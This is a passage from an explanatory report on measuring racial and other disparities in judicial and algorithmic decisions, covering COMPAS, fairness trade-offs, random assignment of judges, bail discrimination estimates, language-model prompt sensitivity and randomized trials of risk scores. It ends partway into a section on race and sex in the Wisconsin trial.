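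### Risk-adjusted regression

Researchers often don't know which controls are tainted. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, propose replacing the list of controls with one number, the estimated probability that the decision was justified. They tried this on 2.2 million police stops in New York, where officers could frisk people they suspected of carrying a weapon.

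1. Using the stops in which officers did frisk someone, they estimated the probability of finding a weapon from all the recorded information, including race.
2. They compared how often officers frisked people of different races who had the same estimated probability.
3. They calculated how far the result could change if officers had also relied on something that the records omitted.

| Comparison with White pedestrians | Odds that officers frisked a Black or Hispanic pedestrian |
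| --- | --- |
| No controls | About 1.7 times as high |
| All recorded information as controls | About 1.2 times as high |
| Estimated risk as the only control | About 2 times as high |

The second figure is too low as a measure of unjustified disparity because the controls included details such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some races but which did little to predict whether someone had a weapon. The risk-adjusted version counts such details only as far as they help predict a weapon. The third figure is higher than the first because the White people police stopped were more likely to be armed. An estimated 2.7% of them carried a weapon, compared with 1.5% of the Black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people stopped. The disparity remained even when Jung and colleagues allowed for a hidden factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding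 a weapon.

The method would also expose the employer rule in the hypothetical benefits office described earlier. An auditor who controls only for entitlement would find that the tool approved 70 of the 80 entitled claimants in Group A and 50 of the 80 in Group B, a gap of 25 percentage points. Also controlling for the number of employers would hide most of that gap.

Risk adjustment works only if the decision has a measurable purpose. A frisk either finds a weapon or doesn't, but a prison sentence may be meant partly for retribution or deterrence, and no later event shows whether it was the right length. Bail has a clearer purpose but is subject to the selective labels problem. The measured outcome can also be biased, which biases the risk estimate.

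A single number can also hide differences that point in opposite directions. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than equally low-risk Black people, but frisked high-risk Black people more often than equally high-risk Hispanic people. Whether one group fared worse overall therefore depends on how the analyst averages across risk levels.

### From court records to tool logs

An auditor can have a complete list of what influenced a software tool's output, which is never possible for a judge's decision. If the log records every input, no unrecorded fact can explain a gap in the outputs. For example, a defendant's remorseful manner in court cannot affect a risk score unless someone enters it in the file. Some language models give varying answers to the same file, but that variation adds noise rather than a hidden difference between groups.

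Having every input makes it easier to make the opposite error of controlling for too much. If race is not an input, the tool treats two people with identical inputs alike, whatever their race. A regression that controls for every input and correctly reproduces the tool's formula will therefore show no racial gap, even if the inputs are strong proxies for race. That result does not establish whether the tool should use a postcode or an arrest count.

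The auditor should instead decide which inputs are legally justified and control only for those, or control for estimated risk or entitlement where reliable measures exist. It also helps to rerun the tool on the logged cases with a suspect input removed or set to the same value for everyone, which is impossible with a judge who has already seen that input. If removing arrest counts shrinks the gap between groups from 12 points to 5, those counts accounted for more than half of it.

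Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research on a risk tool in Virginia, where judges' departures from the tool's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. They suggest that bias may be the reason, but a regression on judges' final decisions still cannot show whether something the judges saw in court justified the longer sentences.

The auditor also has to decide whether to control for the tool's recommendation. A regression without that control estimates the gap in final decisions, including whatever the tool contributed. Adding the control limits the estimate to the gap among people who received the same recommendation, which can hide the tool's disparity completely. The recommendation is then like the gun charge in the invented court. The auditor can avoid this problem by reporting both results.

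### What to log

An agency usually has to start collecting this information before anyone complains, because much of it is impossible to reconstruct later.

| What to record | Why an auditor needs it |
| --- | --- |
| A case number that other agencies also use | To link the output to arrests, charges, appeals and later events |
| Every input, including the exact text of documents | To rerun the case and test for proxies |
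| The full prompt and settings | A small change in wording can change the output |
| The model version, with the date and time | The provider may update or withdraw the model |
| The complete output, including any probabilities | The official may see or keep only part of it |
| The official's edits | To separate what the tool wrote from what the person changed |
| The final decision and its reasons | To measure the disparity that affects people |
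| Protected traits, stored where neither the tool nor the official can see them | To compare groups |

The agency should also record the cases in which nobody used the tool, since officials may consult it only for difficult ones.

Shared case numbers prevent a common error, which is matching a tool's output to the wrong person's records. When the news organisation ProPublica studied a risk tool in Florida, it had to match scores to criminal records by name and date of birth. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that 3.75% of the matches were wrong in a random sample of 400 cases.

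Records that start too late in the process cause a more serious problem. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes a platform that analyses 95,000 California prison records for racial disparities. The records omit misdemeanours, charges that did not lead to a conviction, and cases that ended without a prison sentence. In the federal data, the decision to imprison accounted for most of the racial gap, so an analysis of prison records alone could miss the largest part of a disparity.

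### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Courts use it in bail and sentencing, and in *State v. Loomis* Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider it. COMPAS does not take race as an input, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out.

ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and checked who had a new arrest within two years. It counted a score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

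| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate: share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate: share labelled higher risk among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate: share labelled low risk among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
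| Predictive value: share with a new arrest among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the false positives. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest, COMPAS had labelled 805 higher risk, a rate nearly twice that for White defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that similar shares of the Black and White defendants labelled higher risk had a new arrest, so the label meant about the same thing for both groups. Both sets of figures come from the same eight counts, so both sides could be right about the numbers.

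ProPublica also ran a regression that controlled for age, sex, prior crimes, the seriousness of the charge and later arrests, and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a higher-risk score. COMPAS does not use race, so the difference must come from inputs missing from ProPublica's data or from a mismatch between ProPublica's regression and the tool's formula. The choice of controls is open to dispute. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) treats prior crimes and the seriousness of the charge as factors that could either distort the comparison or be routes by which race affects the score. An analyst should control for them if they distort the comparison, but if race affects the score through them, controlling for them would hide part of that effect.

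### Why the two measures could not both be equal

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the four rates in the table are tied together. Let p be the base rate, PPV the predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false-positive and false-negative rates. Out of N people, pN have a new arrest, and the tool correctly labels (1 − FNR)pN of them higher risk. For each correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones. Dividing the number of incorrect labels by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest gives

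FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If COMPAS had a predictive value of 61% and a false-negative rate of 37% for both groups, close to its overall figures, the last two terms would be the same for both. But p/(1 − p) is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for White defendants, so their false-positive rates would have to be about 43% and 26%. Moving the cut-off between low and higher risk would not remove the conflict.

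The equation still allows a tool with no false positives to have equal error rates in both groups while missing some people who go on to have a new arrest. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) removes this exception by considering every score, not just one label. It requires scores to be calibrated, so that among people in either group with a score of 30%, 30% have a new arrest. It also requires both groups to have the same average score among people with a new arrest (call this y) and the same average score among people without one (call this x).

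If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p. Rearranging gives

x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

Two groups with different base rates can share the same x and y only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means that the tool predicts perfectly. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone produces the scores, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks without software.

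An auditor therefore has to decide in advance which error matters most. If a higher-risk label can put someone in jail, a high false-positive rate means jailing more people who would not have reoffended. If the label leads to extra help, a false negative may do more harm because someone who needs help won't get it. The auditor should still report the base rate and all three performance measures, since the same tool can look fair on one measure and unfair on another.

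Unequal results can come from differences in base rates, but also from ignoring a protected trait, which can make a tool less accurate for people with that trait. In Broward County, 47.5% of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men, so the label overstated women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

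### Where the debate stands

Researchers now largely agree on the arithmetic, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that ProPublica and Northpointe were both right by their own measures. However, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error by ProPublica had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it barely changed the false-positive and false-negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But if those rates stay fixed, the corrected base rate lowers the predictive value for all defendants, meaning the share of those labelled higher risk who had a new arrest, from 61% to about 52%.

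The main disagreement is about whether tools should predict new arrests. Suppose half the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded base rates will be 40% and 30%, so the conflict described above will arise for a tool that predicts arrests, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in outcomes that depend less on policing, such as whether a defendant came to court.

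In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) dispute earlier researchers' argument that making risk scores fairer would make them less accurate and so lead to the release of more people who would commit crimes. They reply that this argument depends on treating biased arrest data as the truth. They also found that common statistical models made the racial bias in the COMPAS data worse instead of just reproducing it. Their work weakens the claim that fairer scores must reduce public safety. It is harder to establish how well any model predicts actual crime because, as they acknowledge, reliable data exist only on who gets arrested.

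Some newer research studies individuals rather than group averages. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Several models can predict reoffending equally well overall and still disagree about a particular prisoner, whose risk rating then depends on which model the prison service happened to choose. To measure this, an auditor would have to run the same logged cases through several equally accurate models and count how many people's ratings change.

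## Using the random assignment of cases to judges

A records study can never rule out that two groups of defendants differ in some way that nobody recorded. Many courts assign cases to judges at random, or nearly so, which partly solves this problem. Over hundreds of cases, each judge should receive about the same mix of offences, criminal histories and lawyers, and of things missing from the records, such as how remorseful the defendants seem. A judge-assignment design uses this to separate the effect of the judge from that of the case.

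Suppose two judges in one courthouse each receive 500 randomly assigned cases, and one imprisons 60% of defendants and the other 40%. Differences between their cases are very unlikely to explain the gap, so some people almost certainly went to prison because of the judge they drew. The 20-point gap is a minimum estimate of the judges' inconsistency, because two judges who both imprison 50% of defendants may still disagree about which defendants to imprison.

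The design can also test for unequal treatment. Suppose one judge imprisons Black defendants 20 percentage points more often than White defendants, and another only 5 points more often. Unrecorded differences between Black and White defendants are unlikely to explain why the gaps differ, because both judges saw the same kinds of people.

### Racial gaps among judges in Chicago

In *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?*, Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2012) applied this design to 34,227 felony cases before 70 judges in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Court clerks typed each case number into a computer, which picked a judge at random. The researchers confirmed that defendants' race, age and sex varied between judges about as much as expected by chance.

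The judges averaged 489 cases each, but only 14% of defendants were White, or about 68 per judge. With so few White defendants each, the racial gap would vary a lot between judges even if they all treated race the same way. To measure this chance variation, the researchers replaced each outcome with that of a randomly chosen defendant of the same race from the same month. This kept the overall racial gap but broke any link between the outcome and the judge. They repeated the process 1,000 times.

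| Difference between judges at the 10th and 90th percentiles | Real decisions | Expected from chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of defendants imprisoned | 20 points | 5 points |
| Racial gap in imprisonment | 18 points | 14 points |
| Racial gap in sentence length | 10.5 months | 9.5 months |

The judges clearly differed in how often they imprisoned people, but the evidence on race is weaker. Chance alone would produce a spread of 14 points, compared with the 18 observed. Independent sources of variation add up as squares, so a rough estimate of the true spread is √(18² − 14²), or about 11 points. The researchers found a statistically significant excess over chance for imprisonment but not for sentence length. The imprisonment result was only just significant after they controlled for the type of crime, and they found no excess in drug cases.

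This design cannot detect a bias that all the judges share. If every judge in Cook County had imprisoned Black defendants 10 percentage points more often than identical White ones, the racial gaps would not have varied between judges and the test would have detected no bias. It also cannot show whether the judges with unusual gaps were too harsh on one group or too lenient on the other.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) points out that racial gaps can also differ between judges because some are better at assessing risk. Suppose 30% of Group A and 40% of Group B would miss court or commit a crime if released on bail. A judge who could foresee this perfectly would release 70% of Group A and 60% of Group B, while a judge who flipped a coin would release 50% of each. The first judge would have a 10-point gap and the second would have none, although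 neither treats equally risky people differently because of their group.

### When the order of cases is not random

The best-known study of extralegal influence on judges shows what can go wrong without random assignment. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. Prisoners won about 65% of the cases heard at the start of a session and almost none at the end. After a meal break, the rate returned to about 65%. The researchers suggested that mental fatigue might lead judges to choose the easier option of refusing.

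Danziger and colleagues compared cases by their position in the session, but the cases were not in random order. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and learned that prisoners without lawyers, who were less likely to win parole, usually went last in each session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline in parole approvals over a session remained after they controlled for legal representation, but they did not report whether it was as steep.

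Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that even a judge who never tired and heard cases in random order could produce a similar decline in favourable rulings. Favourable rulings took an average of 7.4 minutes and unfavourable ones 5.2, and a judge who wants to finish before lunch may avoid starting a case that looks long. In the simulation, with five minutes left, 12% of the favourable cases would fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Since 36% of all cases were favourable, only about 13% of the cases that fit would end in a favourable ruling.

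This explanation requires judges to guess roughly how long a case will take, which Danziger and colleagues doubted they could do. But Glöckner found a smaller artefact even if judges have no such foresight, because the original study dropped the last 5% of rulings in each session, and the ruling that runs into lunch is more likely to be a long, favourable one. Hunger or fatigue may still have an effect, but the fall from 65% to almost zero greatly overstates it.

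An auditor should find out how cases reach each official before treating the allocation as random. Abrams and colleagues did this when one of them spent several days watching the clerks.

### Recovering the risk of people who stayed in jail

In bail decisions, random assignment can also help with the selective labels problem. An auditor would like to compare defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning whether they would miss court or be arrested for a new crime if released. The auditor can observe this only for released defendants, who are probably safer than defendants as a whole because judges try to detain the riskiest people. The size of this difference may also vary by race.

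Arnold and colleagues define discrimination as releasing White and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential at different rates. This definition applies whether the judge relies on race itself or on something correlated with race, such as criminal history.

For each judge and racial group, let r be the share of defendants released and m the share of those released who go on to commit misconduct. Let μ be the share of the whole group who would commit misconduct if everyone were released. Then:

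release rate among people who would comply = r(1 − m) / (1 − μ)

release rate among people who would not comply = rm / μ

Court records contain r and m, so the only unknown is μ. If one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among her defendants would be close to μ, the rate for the whole group, because she received a random share of cases. No judge in New York releases everybody, but some release nearly everyone. Arnold and colleagues plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, separately for each race, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%.

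In this invented court, the two groups are the same size and the trend is a straight line.

| | Group A: released | Group A: misconduct among those released | Group B: released | Group B: misconduct among those released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict judge | 80% | 25% | 70% | 30% |
| Lenient judge | 90% | 27.5% | 85% | 35% |
| Imaginary judge who releases everyone | 100% | 30% | 100% | 40% |

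In the last row, μ is 30% for Group A and 40% for Group B, so out of 100 people in Group A, 70 would comply and 30 would not. The strict judge released 80 of them, of whom 60 complied and 20 did not. She therefore released 86% of those who would comply (60 of 70) and 67% of those who would not (20 of 30). The same calculation for Group B gives 82% (49 of 60) and 53% (21 of 40).

Her gap is therefore about 4 points among people who would comply and 14 among those who would not. The measure of discrimination averages these gaps, weighted by how common each kind of person is across both groups:

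0.65 × 4.0 + 0.35 × 14.2 = 7.6 points

Of the 10-point difference in her overall release rates, 7.6 points come from treating equally risky people differently and 2.4 from the difference in risk.

### New York's judges and an algorithm

Arnold and colleagues applied the method to 595,186 cases that 268 New York City judges handled between 2008 and 2013. The judges released White defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants who appeared in the same court at the same time. They attributed 4.2 of those points, or 62%, to discrimination and the rest to differences in risk. This was the lowest of their three main estimates, and the other two were both 5.4 points. Closing the 4.2-point gap would have meant releasing about 2,600 more Black defendants a year, or detaining that many more White defendants.

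An estimated 87% of judges favoured White defendants to some degree, so the gap was not due to just a few of them. Controlling for criminal history and type of charge would have reduced the estimated gap from 4.2 points to 3.5, but both can themselves be affected by discrimination.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) replaced the judges with a machine-learning model that the researchers built from the same records. The model predicted misconduct from the current charge and criminal history, without using race, ethnicity or gender. They set its cut-off so that it recommended releasing 73% of defendants, the same share that the judges released.

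The model recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for White defendants than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. This difference made up 76% of the model's overall racial gap of 10.4 points. A simpler model, similar to a widely used risk tool, had a gap of 6.7 points among equally risky defendants. Omitting race did not prevent discrimination because the other inputs were proxies for race.

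The researchers' published estimates imply approximately these rates:

| Share recommended for release | White defendants | Black defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 78% | 68% |
| People who would comply | 85% | 83% |
| People who would miss court or be arrested again | 65% | 49% |

Most of the discrimination was among people who would commit misconduct if released. The model was much more likely to recommend release for White defendants in this group. Among people who would comply, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. An auditor who cared only about needless detention could therefore conclude that the model was nearly fair, while one who wanted equal leniency toward people who would commit misconduct would not.

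The model's 7.9-point gap is almost twice the judges' 4.2-point gap, possibly because the judges were less consistent. Random decisions affect both groups equally and shrink any gap between them, whereas the model applied the same proxies to everyone. But no court used this model, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened if judges had seen its advice and sometimes ignored it.

In this case, the selective labels problem had little effect on the measure of discrimination. Using only released defendants would have lowered the estimate by 1.2 points. The auditor could not have known in advance that the error would be this small, and it might be larger in a court that detains more people.

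### Removing the difference from the inputs

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, which appeared in a journal in 2025, went on to remove the discrimination. They considered models that multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, as many risk tools do. In such a model, the gap in scores between equally risky people is

Δ = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + … 

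where each β is an input's weight and each Γ is the average difference in that input between Black and White defendants with the same misconduct potential. For example, if Black defendants have an average of 0.5 more prior convictions than equally risky White defendants, and each conviction adds 4 points to the score, convictions contribute 2 points to the gap.

The method subtracts Γ from each Black defendant's input, which means subtracting 0.5 from the number of convictions, and then refits the model. This makes every Γ zero, so Δ is also zero, whatever the weights. Estimating Γ requires knowing the misconduct potential of people who stayed in jail, which the researchers again inferred by extrapolating across judges.

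A conventional model with 12 inputs gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of equally risky White defendants. The new method removed this gap and also reduced the model's mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, by 12.1%. Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch". The gain in accuracy came from correcting for the selective labels problem, which alone reduced the error by about 12.5%. Removing the racial gap then increased the error slightly.

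The method equalizes average scores, so individual scores can still be wrong. It also requires each defendant's race to adjust the inputs. The researchers acknowledge that a court might treat this as disparate treatment, even though its purpose is to remove a disparate impact.

### Testing the assumptions

All these estimates depend on random assignment. New York's judges rotated between shifts, so the researchers compared only defendants who came before the same court at about the same time. Within those groups, defendants' recorded characteristics did not significantly predict whether they got a lenient judge. The estimates also depend on the judge affecting misconduct only through the release decision. This is plausible for a bail judge, who makes one decision in a hearing of a few minutes, but less so for a judge who also sets conditions and supervises the defendant for months.

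The extrapolation is harder to check because nobody saw what the detained defendants would have done. Arnold and colleagues tested it on an outcome they knew for everyone, a prediction of misconduct based on recorded characteristics. Extrapolating from released defendants came close to the true average for both races. They also calculated the possible range of discrimination without extrapolating. The range was 4 to 7 points when they used judges who released 90% of defendants, and 2 to 9 points when they used judges who released 80%. The method is therefore much less informative in a court where even the most lenient judge detains many people.

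The researchers estimated that 34.6% of White defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants were risky. Given the estimate for White defendants, 51.6% of Black defendants would have had to be risky for there to be no discrimination. However, when the researchers allowed individual judges' behaviour to change over time, the estimates stayed similar but became too imprecise to rule out zero.

The method also assumes that the records measure misconduct equally well for both races. If police arrest Black defendants more readily for the same new crimes, some discrimination will look like a justified response to risk, and the 4.2-point estimate will be too low. The researchers found a similar gap when they counted only missed court dates as misconduct, which depend less on policing.

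The same approach could work in benefits offices, a setting Arnold and colleagues mention, but only if claims are assigned to examiners almost at random and a later outcome shows who was entitled. An office that investigates only the claims it approves would again have the selective labels problem, and its most generous examiners would give the best evidence about the people it refused.

### Treating prompts and runs as judges

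A language model may give different answers on the same file if the model version or prompt wording changes, or if it is simply run again. An auditor can treat each version, prompt or run as a separate judge and run every file through each one, so comparing them doesn't require random assignment. This also reveals disagreements about individual files that comparing overall approval rates would miss.

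As in Cook County, the auditor first has to remove chance variation. Suppose a tool recommends a sentence for the same file ten times under each of 20 differently worded prompts. If repeated runs of a single prompt have a standard deviation of 3 months, averages of ten runs will have a variance of 3²/10 = 0.9 from chance alone. If the 20 averages have a variance of 4.9, the remaining 4.0 comes from the wording, so the wording effect has a standard deviation of 2 months.

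Variation in a tool's answers across repeated runs and across different wordings of the prompt need separate tests because fixing one may not fix the other. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) found that a model can become more stable across repeated runs and less stable across rewordings, or the reverse. An agency that makes its tool give the same answer every time may therefore hide how much that answer depends on the prompt's wording.

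*JudgeSense* (2026) measured both on 25 models that grade other models' work, using 880 items with two wordings each. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks by more than repeated runs of an identical prompt would explain. A model seemed less sensitive to wording when it ran inside an agent harness, software that lets it work through several steps, because its answers had become much less consistent across repeated runs.

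In a hypothetical example, if a tool agrees with itself 98% of the time on one prompt and 88% across two wordings, rewording lowers agreement by 10 points. If the same tool in a harness agrees with itself 80% of the time on one prompt and 76% across wordings, rewording lowers agreement by only 4 points, but claimants get less consistent decisions. The auditor should report all these figures, not just the drop from rewording.

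How people use the tool determines which variation counts as inconsistency in practice. Judges in one courthouse hear cases in the same week, so differences between them directly affect the public. If an agency uses a single fixed prompt, differences between the results of 20 other prompts affect nobody, though they show how arbitrary the choice of prompt was. If each official writes their own prompt, differences between the results of those prompts matter as much as differences between judges.

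### Consistent and biased

Decisions generally differ less between models than between people. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study, found this even across different model families, settings and prompts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), which Oren Gazal of the University of Haifa presented that May, GPT, Gemini, Claude and 123 retired judges sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'.

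The Haifa study also concludes that models can be more accurate than judges, because the models' sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. It acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argues that a model closer to the average must also be closer to any plausible answer. However, a model can be closer to the average than the judges are and still be further from the correct sentence. Suppose three judges give 40, 60 and 80 months, and a model always gives 70. The model is 10 months from the judges' average of 60, while the judges are on average about 13 months from it. If the correct sentence is 40 months, the model is wrong by 30 months and the judges by an average of only 20.

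The models are close to the average partly because they are consistent, and the average includes any bias the judges share. Two cases also provide little evidence of how the models would rank the many offences a court sees.

Consistency and fairness between groups are separate properties. A tool that adds exactly six months to every Black defendant's sentence is consistent within each racial group. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* reports that the model jurors in Sun and colleagues' experiment varied less than the human jurors but were still harsher on the White defendant.

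A uniform bias may also do more harm than the same average bias spread across many judges. A defendant in Cook County had some chance of drawing a judge with a small racial gap, but would have no such chance if every court followed the same tool. A uniform bias is also harder to measure. Arnold and colleagues could estimate the risk of people in jail only because New York's judges disagreed about whom to release. If all 268 had followed one algorithm with one cut-off, there would have been no lenient judges to learn from, and researchers would have needed another source of variation, such as an experiment that released some defendants at random.

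## Trials that give or withhold AI advice in court

A fair tool can still lead to unfair decisions, as in the hypothetical benefits office whose officers reversed more of the tool's refusals for one group than for the other. Studies of bail and sentencing suggest that judges sometimes treat a tool's advice just as unevenly.

### Selective overriding

Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found a similar pattern in Kentucky. A state law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges overrode the default more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar White defendants. Judges in counties with larger White populations also followed the default more often. This difference between counties can alone widen the statewide racial gap, even if each judge treats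 both groups alike.

Stevenson and Doleac studied the Virginia sentencing tool mentioned earlier, which the state introduced in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a defendant's race, age, marital status and employment predicted whether judges departed from the tool's advice, and that the last three were associated with more lenient sentences. Stevenson and Doleac also estimated that always following the advice would have reduced imprisonment and slightly increased reoffending. Their estimate assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had good reasons for imprisoning some of them, the true increase in reoffending would be larger.

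Neither study can rule out that judges saw something in court that the records omit. *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2020) avoided this problem by using a vignette experiment. Judges sentenced a defendant who was either relatively poor or relatively well off, and only some judges saw a risk assessment. Seeing it made them more likely to imprison the poor defendant and less likely to imprison the well-off one. Perhaps judges without the assessment treated poverty as a reason for leniency, while those with it treated poverty as a sign of risk. Averaging the results for the two defendants could have hidden both effects.

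Overriding can also improve decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Angelova and colleagues on 62 bail judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it. The judges who did better were less likely than the others to release people whose cases involved violence against an adult or aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct.

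### How an advice trial works

An advice trial, which lets chance decide when judges see the tool's output, takes five steps:

1. Staff run the tool on every case, including those in which the judge won't see the result.
2. A random rule decides whether the judge receives the output.
3. Defendants don't learn which group they are in, so the tool can affect their later behaviour only through the judge's decision.
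4. Researchers record each decision and follow every defendant for the same length of time.
5. They compare the groups as chance assigned them, even if some judges never looked at the output.

Researchers can randomize cases, defendants or judges. Randomizing cases is efficient because each judge decides some cases with the tool and some without it, so differences between judges largely cancel out. The risk is spillover, where the tool also affects cases in the comparison group. A judge who sees scores in half her cases may learn which defendants tend to score badly and apply that knowledge to the other half. Decisions in the two groups would then be more alike, and the trial would understate the tool's effect.

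Randomizing defendants keeps each person in the same group after every arrest, so a judge can't remember a score from someone's last case and use it when the person returns without one. However, judges can still learn how the tool works from the cases where they see scores. Randomizing judges keeps those without the tool from learning this, unless colleagues share what they have learned or lend them their passwords.

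The disadvantage of randomizing judges is that one judge's cases tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra case adds less information. If each judge hears m cases and a share ρ of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between judges, n cases are worth only about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 20 judges, 100 cases each and ρ = 0.05, the 2,000 cases are worth about 336.

### The Public Safety Assessment in Wisconsin

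In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues describe what they believe was the first real-world randomized trial of a risk score's effect on judges. The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, and tested the Public Safety Assessment, which rates the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula combines these scores with local policy to recommend either cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to be released, or a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return.

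Court staff ran the assessment on every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. Prosecutors couldn't manipulate the numbers because only one clerk knew which number came next. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence about the defendant's job and family.

The published analyses cover 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first 12 months. The table uses counts from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), the preprint of a later paper on the same trial.

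| Tool's recommendation | Judge imposed cash bail without seeing it | Judge imposed cash bail after seeing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| All cases | 25% (238 of 943) | 26% (243 of 948) |

Seeing the tool's recommendation made judges more likely to agree with it, from 69.9% of cases to 75.5%. They became slightly more lenient when it recommended a signature bond and harsher when it recommended cash bail. The two changes cancelled out, which is why the bottom row makes it look as if judges ignored the tool. An auditor who compared only overall bail rates would have missed both changes.

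### Measuring mistakes that nobody can see

It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) count two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who is then arrested again. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again if given a signature bond. Nobody can observe a false positive directly because of the selective labels problem.

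Randomization solves part of it. These are the figures from Imai and colleagues' version of the data:

| Per 100 cases | Without the score | With the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 52.4 | 53.1 |
| Signature bond, new arrest (false negative) | 22.4 | 21.3 |
| Cash bail | 25.2 | 25.6 |

Since chance formed the groups, each should contain about the same share of people who would have no new arrest after a signature bond. Everyone of this kind received either a signature bond, which puts them in the top row, or unnecessary cash bail. If the top row is 0.7 higher with the score, false positives must be 0.7 lower:

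change in false positives = 52.4 − 53.1 = −0.7

The trial therefore measures the change in the number of false positives, but not the number itself. False negatives also fell, by 1.1, so judges made just under 2 fewer mistakes per 100 cases with the score. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9 fewer mistakes to 6 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and adjusted for differences between cases, and they also found no significant improvement.

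The tool alone is harder to evaluate because no group of defendants received whatever it recommended. But the tool and the judge make the same mistakes whenever they agree, so comparing them requires only the cases where they disagree. Suppose that in 100 cases the tool is harsher than the judge in 20 and the judge is harsher in 10. The judge gave signature bonds in the first 20, so the outcomes are known. If 14 of those people had no new arrest, the tool would have made 14 false positives, and the judge made 6 false negatives.

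In the other 10 cases, the judge imposed cash bail and nobody knows what would have happened without it. If none of the 10 would have led to a new arrest, the judge made 10 false positives that the tool would have avoided. If all 10 would have led to a new arrest, the judge made no false positives in these cases. The tool would therefore make between 4 and 14 more false positives than the judge. Its total number of mistakes could be from 2 fewer to 18 more than the judge's. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such ranges by using the outcomes of similar cases in the other half of the trial.

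Their real results resemble this example. Following the tool every time would have caused substantially more false positives, but the effect on mistakes overall was less certain. They could conclude that judges did better than the tool if a false positive was at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. At lower ratios, they could not tell which was better.

The researchers also tested Llama 3, an open language model, which would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did. The model is now old, and they gave it only 12 facts about each defendant, such as prior convictions, without the police account or anything the defence said.

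### Race and sex in the Wisconsin trial

The racial gap in bail decisions barely changed. Imai and colleagues' counts give these rates:

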